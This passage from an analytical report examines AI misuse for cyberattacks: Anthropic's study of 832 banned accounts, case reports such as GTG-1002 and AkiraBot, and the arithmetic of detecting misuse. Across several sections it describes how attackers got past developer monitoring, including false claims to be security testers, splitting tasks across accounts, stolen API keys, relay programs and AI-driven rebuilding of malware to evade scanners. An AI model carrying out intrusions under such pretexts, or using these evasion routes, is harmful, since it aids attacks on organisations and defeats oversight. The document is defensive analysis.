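Forums and decoys show misuse only from the outside, but AI developers can examine the accounts themselves. In June 2026, three Anthropic employees published statistics on 832 accounts that the company had banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines what the account holders had used Claude for and which of them posed the greatest risk. Analysts usually include an attacker's apparent skill and range of methods in an adversary profile, but the study found that both were weak guides to risk. How much this counts against profiling depends on how Anthropic chose the accounts and measured the risk.

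### 832 accounts and a score out of 100

Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It banned others in the same period, but the study includes only accounts with enough detail to identify the user's techniques. An account that Anthropic closed after two suspicious requests would probably be missing from it.

For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. The most common use was writing malware, which 560 accounts (67%) did. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one computer in a victim's network to others).

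Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. "Threat" is worth up to 35 points and covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they seem, what other intelligence suggests about them and how they try to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" is also worth up to 35 and covers how much the model can help with the request and which interface the user chose. Coding agents and direct programmatic access get more points than the chat window because they can automate actions. "Impact" is worth up to 30 and covers actual or possible consequences.

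Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any of the three will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to identify cases that deserve attention even when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose someone clearly intends harm and gets Claude to write working malware, but investigators find no victim. The account might get 30 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these would give zero, while adding them gives 58.

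However, adding the points can give the same total to cases that need different responses. A beginner who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program while experimenting might get 5, 33 and 20 points, which also makes 58. Anthropic would want to ban the user in the first case, but in the second it would mainly want to fix a safeguard.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They sometimes treat it as a measure of uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with a model than without it, but it doesn't measure that. An expert who could have quickly written the same malware alone may get as many points for Claude's help as a novice who could never have written it.

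### Skill and breadth explain little of the score

To test whether skilled users were riskier, Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the score and compared the grade with the remaining points. The correlation was 0.28. Squaring this gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation. These shares overlap because skilled users also tried slightly more techniques. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

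Risk scores did not differ significantly between people who used only the chat window, only programmatic access or only coding agents. This is odd, because the interface counts towards the score. Perhaps it adds only a few points, or perhaps chat users scored higher on something else. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and only about 166 did not, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

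The low correlation for skill may be partly due to measurement error. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. Someone who tells a coding agent to "get in and see what's there" could be an expert saving time or a novice with no idea how to do it. If only 60% of the variation in the skill grade reflected real differences, and the same was true of the rest of the score, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.47, and skill would explain 22% of the variation. Measurement may also inflate the correlation, since both numbers come from the same conversations and an alarming conversation may raise both.

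The choice of accounts could also hide a link between skill and harm. In a hypothetical set of 100 accounts, half belong to skilled users, and half of the skilled users and half of the unskilled ones do serious harm. If the developer notices only accounts whose users are skilled, harmful or both, it misses the 25 whose users are neither. Among the 75 it does see, half of the skilled users and all of the unskilled ones are harmful, so skilled users would look safer even though skill makes no difference. The same effect could shrink or hide a real tendency for skilled users to be riskier.

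Even a correlation of 0.47 would leave most of the variation unexplained, so a developer shouldn't ignore an account because its owner seems clumsy. But the study tests only a small part of profiling. It provides little evidence on whether an attacker's identity, motives or habits help to predict what they will do, and it doesn't count the accounts that belonged to known groups. An analyst who recognises a particular espionage group may still have a good idea of whom it will target next.

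### What attackers ask for

Guru and colleagues found that what people asked Claude to do was a stronger marker. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The highest-risk accounts were three to five times as likely as the others to use Claude for a few related techniques, such as extracting stored passwords or planting web shells (small programs that give an attacker control of a hacked web server). But phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

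This is plausible, because someone who needs help with lateral movement is usually already inside a network, while someone writing malware may never use it. But part of the link probably comes from how the score is calculated. Up to 30 points are for actual or possible consequences, and an intruder in a live network will tend to get more of those points than someone still preparing.

Lateral movement is also less informative than the difference in averages suggests. If the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary, were 15 points, an account that used lateral movement would outscore one that didn't only about seven times in ten. Because so few accounts used it, lateral movement would explain only about 3% of the variation across all 832 accounts, less than skill does. It would explain as much as skill only if the standard deviation were about nine points or less.

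Treating the use of Claude for lateral movement as a sign of the worst cases would also produce many false alarms. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analyses 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same data, reports that Anthropic rated less than 1% of them as high or critical risk. At that rate, at most eight of the 832 accounts would have such a rating. Even if all eight had used Claude for lateral movement, the other 46 accounts that did so would have been rated lower.

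Someone who asks for help with lateral movement, which means reaching other computers on a network, has usually broken into the first one already, so the request comes too late to warn of the break-in. It could still give a few hours' or days' notice of data theft or ransomware, which might be enough if the developer can identify and reach the victim.

### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

Anthropic rated 33.5% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months of the study, and 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving from preparing attacks to working inside victims' networks, and that less skilled people are increasingly doing this too. They add that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

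Since so few accounts were high or critical risk, nearly all of the rise must come from accounts moving from low to medium. Lateral movement alone can't explain the rise, because only 54 accounts used it all year, while the rise amounts to about 94 more accounts at medium risk or above if each half-year had about 416 accounts.

Attackers' requests changed much less than the risk ratings did. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. Use of Claude to find user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while use for building malware and other tools fell by 12% and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit the explanation that attackers are using Claude at later stages of an attack, but they look too small to produce such a large jump in risk.

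The jump from 33.5% to 56.1% in the share of accounts rated medium or higher may look larger than it is because of where the line between low and medium falls. About 45% of accounts over the whole year were medium or higher, so the line is probably close to the average score, where many accounts cluster. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, a rise of six to nine points in the average would be enough to produce the jump.

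The score could have risen by six to nine points without any change in the attackers. Claude improved during the year, and the score counts how much the model can help, so the same request might have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. The danger would really have increased, but the better model would have caused the increase. More people may also have switched to coding agents, which score higher than the chat window.

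Better detection could produce the whole rise. In an invented example, the attackers do not change, and there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk accounts in each half-year. In the first half, investigators find 280 of the low-risk accounts and 140 of the medium-risk ones, so a third of the accounts they find are medium-risk. They then get a better tool for spotting intrusions and spend less time on crude malware. In the second half, they find 220 low-risk and 280 medium-risk accounts, which raises the medium-risk share to 56%.

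Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic responded to the study by expanding its detection to cover the techniques that go with high scores. That is sensible, but next year's banned accounts will probably include more of those techniques whether or not attackers use them more. To measure the real trend, Anthropic could keep a copy of its old detection system running and count only what that system catches. It could also have people review a random sample of accounts every month.

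### What ATT&CK cannot record about AI agents

All 13,873 observations matched an ATT&CK entry, but this does not show that the catalogue's coverage is good, because Anthropic was looking for techniques in it and behaviour without an entry could not be counted. Guru and colleagues point out that in June 2026 ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the steps of an attack, decides where to go next or carries out the work without a person.

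For example, one attacker asks Claude for a command to list the users on a hacked machine, runs it, reads the result and asks for the next one. Another sets up an agent that carries out the same five steps against 30 companies overnight. Both would have the same five ATT&CK entries. Guru and colleagues give the example of GTG-1002, the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as its 30, and several low-risk accounts used more.

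They expect the system an attacker builds around the model to become a better sign of risk than the list of techniques, because more people will use AI for work inside networks. The prediction is reasonable, although the study has one detailed example and no measure of autonomy for the other 831 accounts. Anthropic could measure autonomy by recording how many actions the model took for each human instruction.

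The same limitation affects Verizon's conclusion that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. To measure how rare a technique was, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue use it. The median was 55 programs, and less than 2.5% of observations involved techniques that at most one program uses. This supports the argument that most misuse is ordinary crime done faster. But Verizon notes that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue, so the measure could not have detected a new method.

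ATT&CK has changed since the study. In April 2026, MITRE split "defense evasion", the largest category in Anthropic's data at 84% of the accounts, into two tactics. In October, it added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Guru and colleagues had asked for broader categories that cut across tactics and describe how an agent connects them. These changes should make future counts more informative, but Anthropic would have to reclassify the old accounts before comparing them with new ones.

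### A test of prediction

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had already caught, so a link between lateral movement and high scores in this group doesn't show that either would have identified the next serious attacker. To find out, Anthropic would need to build a rule from earlier accounts and test it on later ones (an out-of-time test), as researchers have done with software flaws.

Anthropic would first need an outcome that doesn't depend on its own score, such as a confirmed break-in at a real organisation. It could build a rule for predicting that outcome from accounts active between March and August 2025, using only the first few days of each account's activity. It would then apply the same rule, unchanged, to accounts opened from September onwards. Investigators who hadn't seen the predictions would decide which accounts led to break-ins. Testing separate rules based on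 skill, breadth and requested techniques would show which gave the most correct warnings, and how many days ahead.

The test would have to include accounts that Anthropic never banned. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks, and these testers also need help with lateral movement. If 5,000 of them ask Claude about it for every 50 criminals who do, a rule that flags everyone who asks will be right about 1% of the time. Researchers can't see this problem in the 832 banned accounts because they include no legitimate users.

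Bans make the test harder because if Anthropic closes an account on its third day, nobody will know what the user would have done on the tenth. The best evidence would probably come from accounts that Anthropic caught late, since it could check whether the rule would have flagged their activity in the first few days. These accounts are not typical of all misuse, but an earlier warning would have helped most with them.

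### Looking for the same trend elsewhere

Data from another developer would help show whether the rise is specific to Claude. The Google reports discussed earlier mostly describe cases and general trends, which are hard to compare with a score for each account. As a simple comparison, two developers could exchange anonymised summaries of 100 accounts and score each other's. If their scores for the same accounts differed widely, the score would depend too much on who applied it.

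The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that the most capable attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that the data probably understate their activity. Their absence could also affect the result for skill. If the best attackers avoid Claude, or use it only for harmless-looking tasks, banned accounts will vary less in skill than attackers generally, which usually lowers a correlation.

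Verizon's data come from victims and cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted attempts to gain entry in Anthropic's data, but its share of the breaches in Verizon's data has barely changed in several years. The number of phishing breaches could still have risen if the total number of breaches did. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it may be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom the report doesn't cover.

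Attacks on software flaws accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted attempts. Attackers got in this way in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. AI may have contributed to the increase, but companies also fell behind on fixing flaws. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws, down from 38%.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, almost the same period as Anthropic's study. Anthropic also found an increase, but victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. They may recognise a cloned voice on the phone, but malware that Claude helped to write may look like any other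 malware. Victims may also be looking harder for AI than they were a year ago.

### Rising risk and little disruption

Anthropic's report of growing danger seems to contradict the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, who found little disruption of cybercrime and summed up their advice to industry, governments and police as "don't panic". Much of the contradiction arises because the two studies measured different things. Hughes and colleagues looked for changes in how criminals organise their businesses and who can join them, while Guru and colleagues scored individual accounts. Several hundred people could do riskier things with Claude without changing how cybercrime works.

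The forum data also end on 10 December 2025, roughly halfway through the six months in which Anthropic saw more medium-risk accounts. If the change came mainly in early 2026, Hughes and colleagues could not have seen it. And someone who has successfully used Claude inside a company's network has little reason to post about it.

Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of evidence from companies. They write that reports from the security industry have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon", and note that AI companies generally don't release their data for others to check. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant and from interest in AI security, although a report about many criminals using its product doesn't obviously help to sell it. Academics have commitments too, and Collier, who co-wrote the forum study, had argued for years that cybercrime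 is duller and less innovative than people think.

The forum evidence and Guru and colleagues' report differ on beginners. On the forums, AI mostly helped people who could already program, and novices got little out of it. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill users were using Claude in live operations. Both could be right if coding agents improved enough in late 2025 to do what novices couldn't. But Guru and colleagues may also have classed skilled people as novices because they wrote short prompts, or counted practice exercises as live operations.

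Anthropic's September 2026 report does not settle the question. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) introduces the report's cyber cases with the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". That fits the forum study's account of how criminals innovate, but cheaper attacks can still mean many more victims. Only one of the report's cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, and it was not a cyberattack, so neither study provides much evidence of what attackers can do with those models.

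Anthropic could check how many of the users who asked for help inside a network were in a victim's network. If most were practising on their own machines or had failed to break in, the forum researchers' scepticism would be justified, however high the accounts scored. If victims confirmed most of the break-ins, the forums would be a poor guide to this kind of misuse. Anthropic could also search the forum archive for banned users' email addresses and usernames. If hardly any appeared there, the two studies would be about different people.

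Settling the dispute about beginners requires evidence from outside both studies. Police could record whether the people they arrest for computer break-ins had any hacking experience before they started using AI. If Guru and colleagues are right, the share without such experience should rise in 2026 and 2027, including among people who had never posted on a forum.

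## Case reports from AI developers and how late misuse is detected

Reports on individual operations sometimes show how long attackers had been active before anyone noticed them, which statistics on banned accounts don't. The delay is often long enough for an attacker to complete the operation.

A simple example is AkiraBot, a program that advertises a dubious service for raising Google rankings by filling in contact forms and chat boxes on small businesses' websites. *AkiraBot*, a report from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes how the program copied text from each website and had an OpenAI model write a message to suit that business. Every message was different, so spam filters couldn't catch them by looking for repeated text. By January 2025, the program's logs listed more than 80,000 websites it had successfully spammed.

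According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, nobody noticed the spam campaign for four months, the time between the oldest files SentinelLABS found, from September 2024, and the January 2025 logs. But SentinelLABS also found newer files and described the activity as continuing when it published its findings in April 2025, so the delay may have been closer to seven months. OpenAI disabled the spammers' API key only after SentinelLABS shared its research.

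OpenAI had good reason to expect a customer like this, because in 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had named tools for web spam as a likely misuse. But the prompts asked only for marketing messages, which is a legitimate use. The spammers generated 80,000 messages in four months, or about 650 a day, so to OpenAI they probably looked like a small marketing company. The abuse was much easier to see on the websites that received the messages.

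### Seven cases compared

The table below compares AkiraBot with six other operations. Anthropic labels attackers who misuse AI with the letters GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and a number. It describes GTG-2002, an extortionist, in *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and GTG-1002, a Chinese espionage group, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

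Anthropic's September 2026 report covers GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, and GTG-50014, several criminals whom the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Microsoft (2026) investigated what appears to be the same Russian group and gives dates that Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the Chinese influence operation, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes the zero-day exploit.

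| Case | First known misuse | Detected | Who noticed | Harm already done | Published | Had anyone predicted this kind of misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AkiraBot (spam) | September 2024 | Unknown, by April 2025 | SentinelLABS | About 80,000 websites spammed | April 2025 | Yes, OpenAI in 2019 |
| GTG-2002 (extortion) | Unknown | June 2025 | Anthropic | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month | August 2025 | Partly: Britain's cyber security centre in 2024, but only for well-resourced groups |
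| GTG-1002 (espionage) | Early September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 targets attacked, a handful breached | November 2025 | Yes, the same centre in 2024 |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" (propaganda and harassment) | Mid-October 2025 for the plan described below; otherwise unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | A small smear campaign; the user also claimed to have silenced dissidents | 25 February 2026 | Yes, OpenAI in 2019 |
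| AI-developed zero-day exploit | Unknown | Unknown, before the planned mass attack | Google Threat Intelligence Group | None known | 11 May 2026 | Unclear, but defenders' AI could already find such flaws |
| GTG-20006 (espionage) | February 2026 | Unknown | Microsoft and Anthropic; unknown who was first | Email stolen from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records | 31 July and 10 September 2026 | Broadly, Anthropic in November 2025 |
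| GTG-50014 (suspected ShinyHunters affiliates) | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Over a terabyte stolen from one company; data of about 200 organisations taken through another | 10 September 2026 | Broadly, Anthropic in August 2025 |

GTG-1002 is the only case with a date for both the first misuse and its detection. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House hearing that the company detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity, and staff began investigating immediately. They spent another ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks after the first attack.

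The security training organisation SANS considers two weeks fast for an operation this hard to detect, but notes that the attackers' AI could work on 30 targets during that time. Anthropic reported that the AI made thousands of requests at peak times, at a rate of several operations per second, not the thousands of requests per second that SANS states. The lower rate is still far faster than a person can work.

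In the extortion case, Anthropic wrote that the criminal had potentially affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month". It didn't say when the operation began, so the operation may have lasted longer than a month. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from victims, and occasionally more. Anthropic started building a classifier for this type of activity only after finding the case.

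The date when GTG-20006 began misusing Claude is also uncertain. Microsoft writes that the group had used AI in its operations since February 2026 and had been redirecting hotel guests' internet traffic since early May, but doesn't say which models it used at each point. The misuse of Claude could have begun before or after February.

Two weeks is a long time compared with how fast some of these attackers work. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. If Anthropic had taken two weeks to detect that attack, the criminals would already have had all the tokens for more than 12 days.

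### Who noticed, and what they could have expected

Outsiders prompted several other investigations. OpenAI began looking into a pro-Russian propaganda operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. Researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic. Public reporting led Anthropic to many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean remote workers.

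OpenAI also banned accounts that ran a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers and FBI officials who could recover the money. The FBI had warned about this scam in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report, though OpenAI doesn't say when it first noticed the accounts.

Developers sometimes report catching propaganda early. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the sites built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. Most covert propaganda never finds many readers, so the lack of an audience doesn't show that Anthropic acted quickly.

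Somebody had predicted most of these kinds of misuse, but usually too broadly to help investigators decide which accounts to examine. Knowledge of a particular attacker could be more useful. Microsoft considers GTG-20006's apparent counterpart to be part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its aims rarely change, and since August 2024 it had used device code phishing, which tricks people into logging the attacker in to their accounts by entering a code on a genuine Microsoft page.

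In 2026 the group combined this trick with hacked hotel Wi-Fi. According to Anthropic, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. A list of old file fingerprints would have been of little use against the rebuilt versions. But a diplomat who knew the group's habits would have had good reason to distrust an unexpected request for a code, whether or not AI was involved.

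### How autonomous was GTG-1002?

GTG-1002 became famous because Claude did so much of the work, including an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic. The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Where it got in, it collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main steps, such as attacking a weakness Claude had found or using stolen passwords.

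Some experts thought this made the operation sound too independent. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the hardest part was building the software framework that divided attacks into tasks and managed the results. People built it, and they also had to check Claude's findings because it exaggerated and sometimes invented passwords.

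Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all standard and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the operation but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had actually sped up and which ordinary tools could have done.

The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In Anthropic's two worked examples, a person spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing work that took Claude between one and six hours, or roughly 3% to 5% of the total time. Counting work on the framework raises the human share instead. Suppose programmers spend 60 days on the framework, and a campaign then takes 100 days of work, ten of them done by people. People have then done 70 of the 160 days' work, or 44%. If they use the same framework for ten such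 campaigns, their share falls to 15%.

Klein's point about the framework therefore matters less each time someone reuses that framework. Attackers may not even have to build one, since Anthropic reports that two later groups used free, publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI.

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's operating model "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". It gave examples from a state espionage group, criminals and a lone political activist. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises this as AI removing the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

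Misuse may be moving in that direction, but Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. "Every class" could mean only one or two operations in each. Even in these cases, people chose most of the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

The spread of GTG-1002's techniques was predictable. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used it to automate much of a ransomware attack. In November that year Anthropic predicted that the techniques would spread, and ten months later it reported that they had. The prediction included no date or number, and Anthropic also judged the outcome. Still, a software company that read the November report could reasonably have started preparing for criminals with the same methods. Although the report came too late for GTG-1002's victims, it was early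 enough to help some of the organisations that other attackers targeted in 2026.

### The exploit Google found before its mass use

Google's zero-day case is the clearest exception to the pattern of late detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw prominent cybercriminals planning together to attack many computers at once. Its analysts found that the attack code exploited an unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The flaw let an attacker with a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication. Google told the tool's developer and thinks that finding the flaw "may have prevented its use".

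Google is highly confident that AI helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The flaw was also of a kind that language models are good at finding. The tool's programmer had written an exception that contradicted the login rules. Ordinary scanners can miss such a contradiction because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe input, whereas a model can detect it from the code.

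Google doesn't believe that the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so its usage records probably didn't reveal the plan. It called the criminals "prominent", which suggests that analysts already knew of them. Google most likely combined adversary profiling with some way of monitoring the group. Analysts could have found the exploit code in a private forum, on a server or while investigating another break-in. Google hasn't explained how it got the code, so other defenders can't easily copy its success.

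The practice intercepted misuse but didn't predict it. Google found the exploit before the mass attack, but after the criminals had used a model to develop it. There is no sign that Google foresaw that these particular people would turn to AI, and it could have intercepted an exploit written by hand in the same way.

This is still good news for defenders, because criminals have to prepare for a large attack, and their preparation can leave traces whether a person or an AI writes the code. Google mentions another success, in which its AI agent Big Sleep helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use. But two successes don't show how often Google finds such plans in time. If it fails to intercept an attack, investigators may never link that attack to a plan that someone could have discovered. AI also shortens the preparation, so analysts will have less time to find the traces.

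The words "may have" also matter because the criminals could have tested the exploit on a few real victims before Google found it. Organisations that use the tool could search their old login records for people who got in without the second check.

### What usage records miss

Usage records reveal the most when one person does everything through one account. Serious attackers often don't, and the Chinese influence operation shows how much activity can take place outside a single account.

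In mid-October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The plan had six parts, including complaints from fake foreign residents and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report covering five of the six parts. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags on several websites, where it had been spreading since late October.

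The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports by the same user described teams running Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says more generally that attackers may use different models at different stages.

OpenAI's records therefore contained a detailed plan perhaps two weeks before the campaign became visible. This is closer to anticipation than anything else in the table, but only if somebody read the plan in time, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did. A warning probably wouldn't have made much difference here. The user wrote that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, and the campaign videos OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each.

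Attackers can also divide their work among accounts with the same developer. GTG-1002 used many accounts for different parts of its attacks, and each part could pass for an ordinary security test. Graham said the malicious pattern became visible only when the parts were put together.

Misuse through stolen keys is harder still to detect, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50029, an activist who attacked European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. Anthropic found that the activist had got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The owners' long history of harmless use, which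 would normally suggest that a customer is trustworthy, helped to hide the attacker. The customer might notice the misuse first, from an unexpectedly large bill.

Resellers also make it hard to tell who sent which request. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese-linked group that used a relay program to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Such a program can send many people's requests through one account and spread one person's requests over many accounts. Someone who sends 1,000 requests through 50 accounts leaves an average of 20 in each, and loses 2% of their capacity when the developer bans one.

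Buyers may not know which model they are using. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to another model, and also stole their Anthropic logins. An investigator who found a criminal's receipt for Claude access could search Anthropic's records and find no trace of that criminal's requests.

Privately run open-weight models leave no usage records. Graham told the U.S. House of Representatives that if China's own models became good enough, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic supports, but his point about visibility is sound whether or not the limits are a good idea.

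Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the Chinese state group GTG-1002 had used Claude when it could have used a private model. She told CyberScoop that the group may have wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group used an American model because American models were the best. If Saade is right, GTG-1002 was unusually easy to catch, and developers would need longer to find a group that was trying to hide.

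These gaps make the delays in case reports look shorter than they are. A developer can date the misuse only from the first activity it has connected to the attacker, which may leave out earlier work with a stolen key or another model.

### Ninety offenders among a thousand false alarms

Even when a developer's records contain the evidence, finding it may take a long time because serious offenders are rare. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to serious offenders, and its detector flags 90% of the offenders and only 0.1% of everyone else. The detector will miss ten offenders and flag the other 90 along with about 1,000 innocent users, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to offenders.

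The developer could ban all 1,090 accounts immediately, but that would ban 11 innocent customers for every offender. Many of those customers might be genuine security testers, which is what GTG-1002 pretended to be. If the offender is using a stolen key, an immediate ban could also shut down the software of the key's owner, which might be a hospital or a bank.

At two hours per account, checking every flagged account by hand would take 2,180 hours, or more than seven weeks for ten investigators who each spend 30 hours a week on checks. New flags would keep arriving in the meantime. If the investigators took the accounts in random order, the average flagged offender would wait about three and a half weeks, and many of the attackers in the table would have done most of their damage by then.

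A second automated check could shorten the queue. If it covers a longer period of activity, keeps 80% of the flagged offenders and clears 95% of the innocent people, 72 offenders and 50 innocent people would remain, and the same team could review them all in less than a week. But the second check would drop 18 offenders, so the developer would miss 28 of the 100. The check may also have to wait several days for enough activity to judge.

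Threat intelligence can help a developer decide which accounts to check first. Suppose reports on known groups, their servers and their methods narrow the search to 10,000 accounts that include 50 of the 100 offenders. The original detector would flag 45 offenders and about ten innocent people in this group, so 82% of its flags would be right. Investigators could check all 55 accounts in two or three days. Of the other 50 offenders, about 45 would still be in the long queue and the detector would miss five. These 50 would tend to be newcomers and people with unfamiliar methods.

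Anthropic wrote that the sustained nature of GTG-1002's attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that Anthropic's system needed a certain amount of activity before it flagged the attack. Anthropic didn't say whether a weaker signal had appeared earlier and not yet been reviewed. If developers published the dates of the first misuse, the first automated flag and the ban in each case, outsiders could tell whether the developers need better detectors or more investigators.

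## Intelligence requirements and what AI developers ask their analysts

How long misuse goes unnoticed depends partly on what analysts look at first. An organisation can direct them with an intelligence requirement, which states the decision someone has to make, the question the analysts should answer, the deadline, the signs that would point to each answer, and the sources where those signs might appear.

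### From a vague question to a useful one

"What are the emerging threats to our models?" is a poor requirement. An analyst could answer it with a list of everything in the news, and the person who asked wouldn't have to do anything differently.

Intelligence requirements work better when they start from a decision. Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026) suggests interviewing two or three senior colleagues about the decisions they make each month, then looking for ones that intelligence could inform. The advice is sound, although Flare sells threat intelligence and so has an interest in finding more uses for it.

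The question then needs an answer that somebody can check later and a deadline before the decision. Analysts should also write down the signs they will look for in advance, because almost any evidence can seem to support a hunch afterwards. When they match each sign to a source, they may find that they can't observe some of them. They can then look for a partner who can, or warn the decision-maker that the answer will be mostly guesswork.

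### Will fraud groups automate whole conversations?

Suppose an AI developer plans a 1 March release for an agent that can run for weeks and send messages through other apps. By 15 February, managers must decide whether new customers have to prove their identity before the agent can message strangers. The managers ask their analysts, "Will fraud groups use agents to run whole scam conversations within six months?"

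This question is much better than one about emerging threats, but the word "whole" is ambiguous. Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff collect the money themselves. If a whole conversation includes that step, the correct answer could be no even though agents do everything else and victims lose just as much. The answer also depends on what the developer decides, since an identity check might drive the groups to a competitor.

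A more precise version would be: "If we release the agent without an identity check, will at least three unconnected fraud groups use it by 31 August to run conversations from the first message to the request for money, without anyone writing or approving the messages?" The analysts have to answer by 10 February. They might look for these signs.

| Sign | Points to | Practice that could supply it |
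|---|---|---|
| Each worker in a scam compound now handles dozens of conversations | Yes | Adversary profiling, through interviews with people who have left |
| A seller of scam agents has repeat customers | Yes | Forum monitoring |
| A dating app finds groups of fake profiles that never sleep and write like a language model | Yes | Indicator sharing |
| Syndicates are still advertising for large numbers of chat workers | No | Forum monitoring, including Telegram |
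| Known scammers use the developer's current models only to translate or polish single messages | No | Adversary profiling, using usage records |
| An agent still costs more to run than a worker | No | Adversary profiling, plus the developer's own prices |

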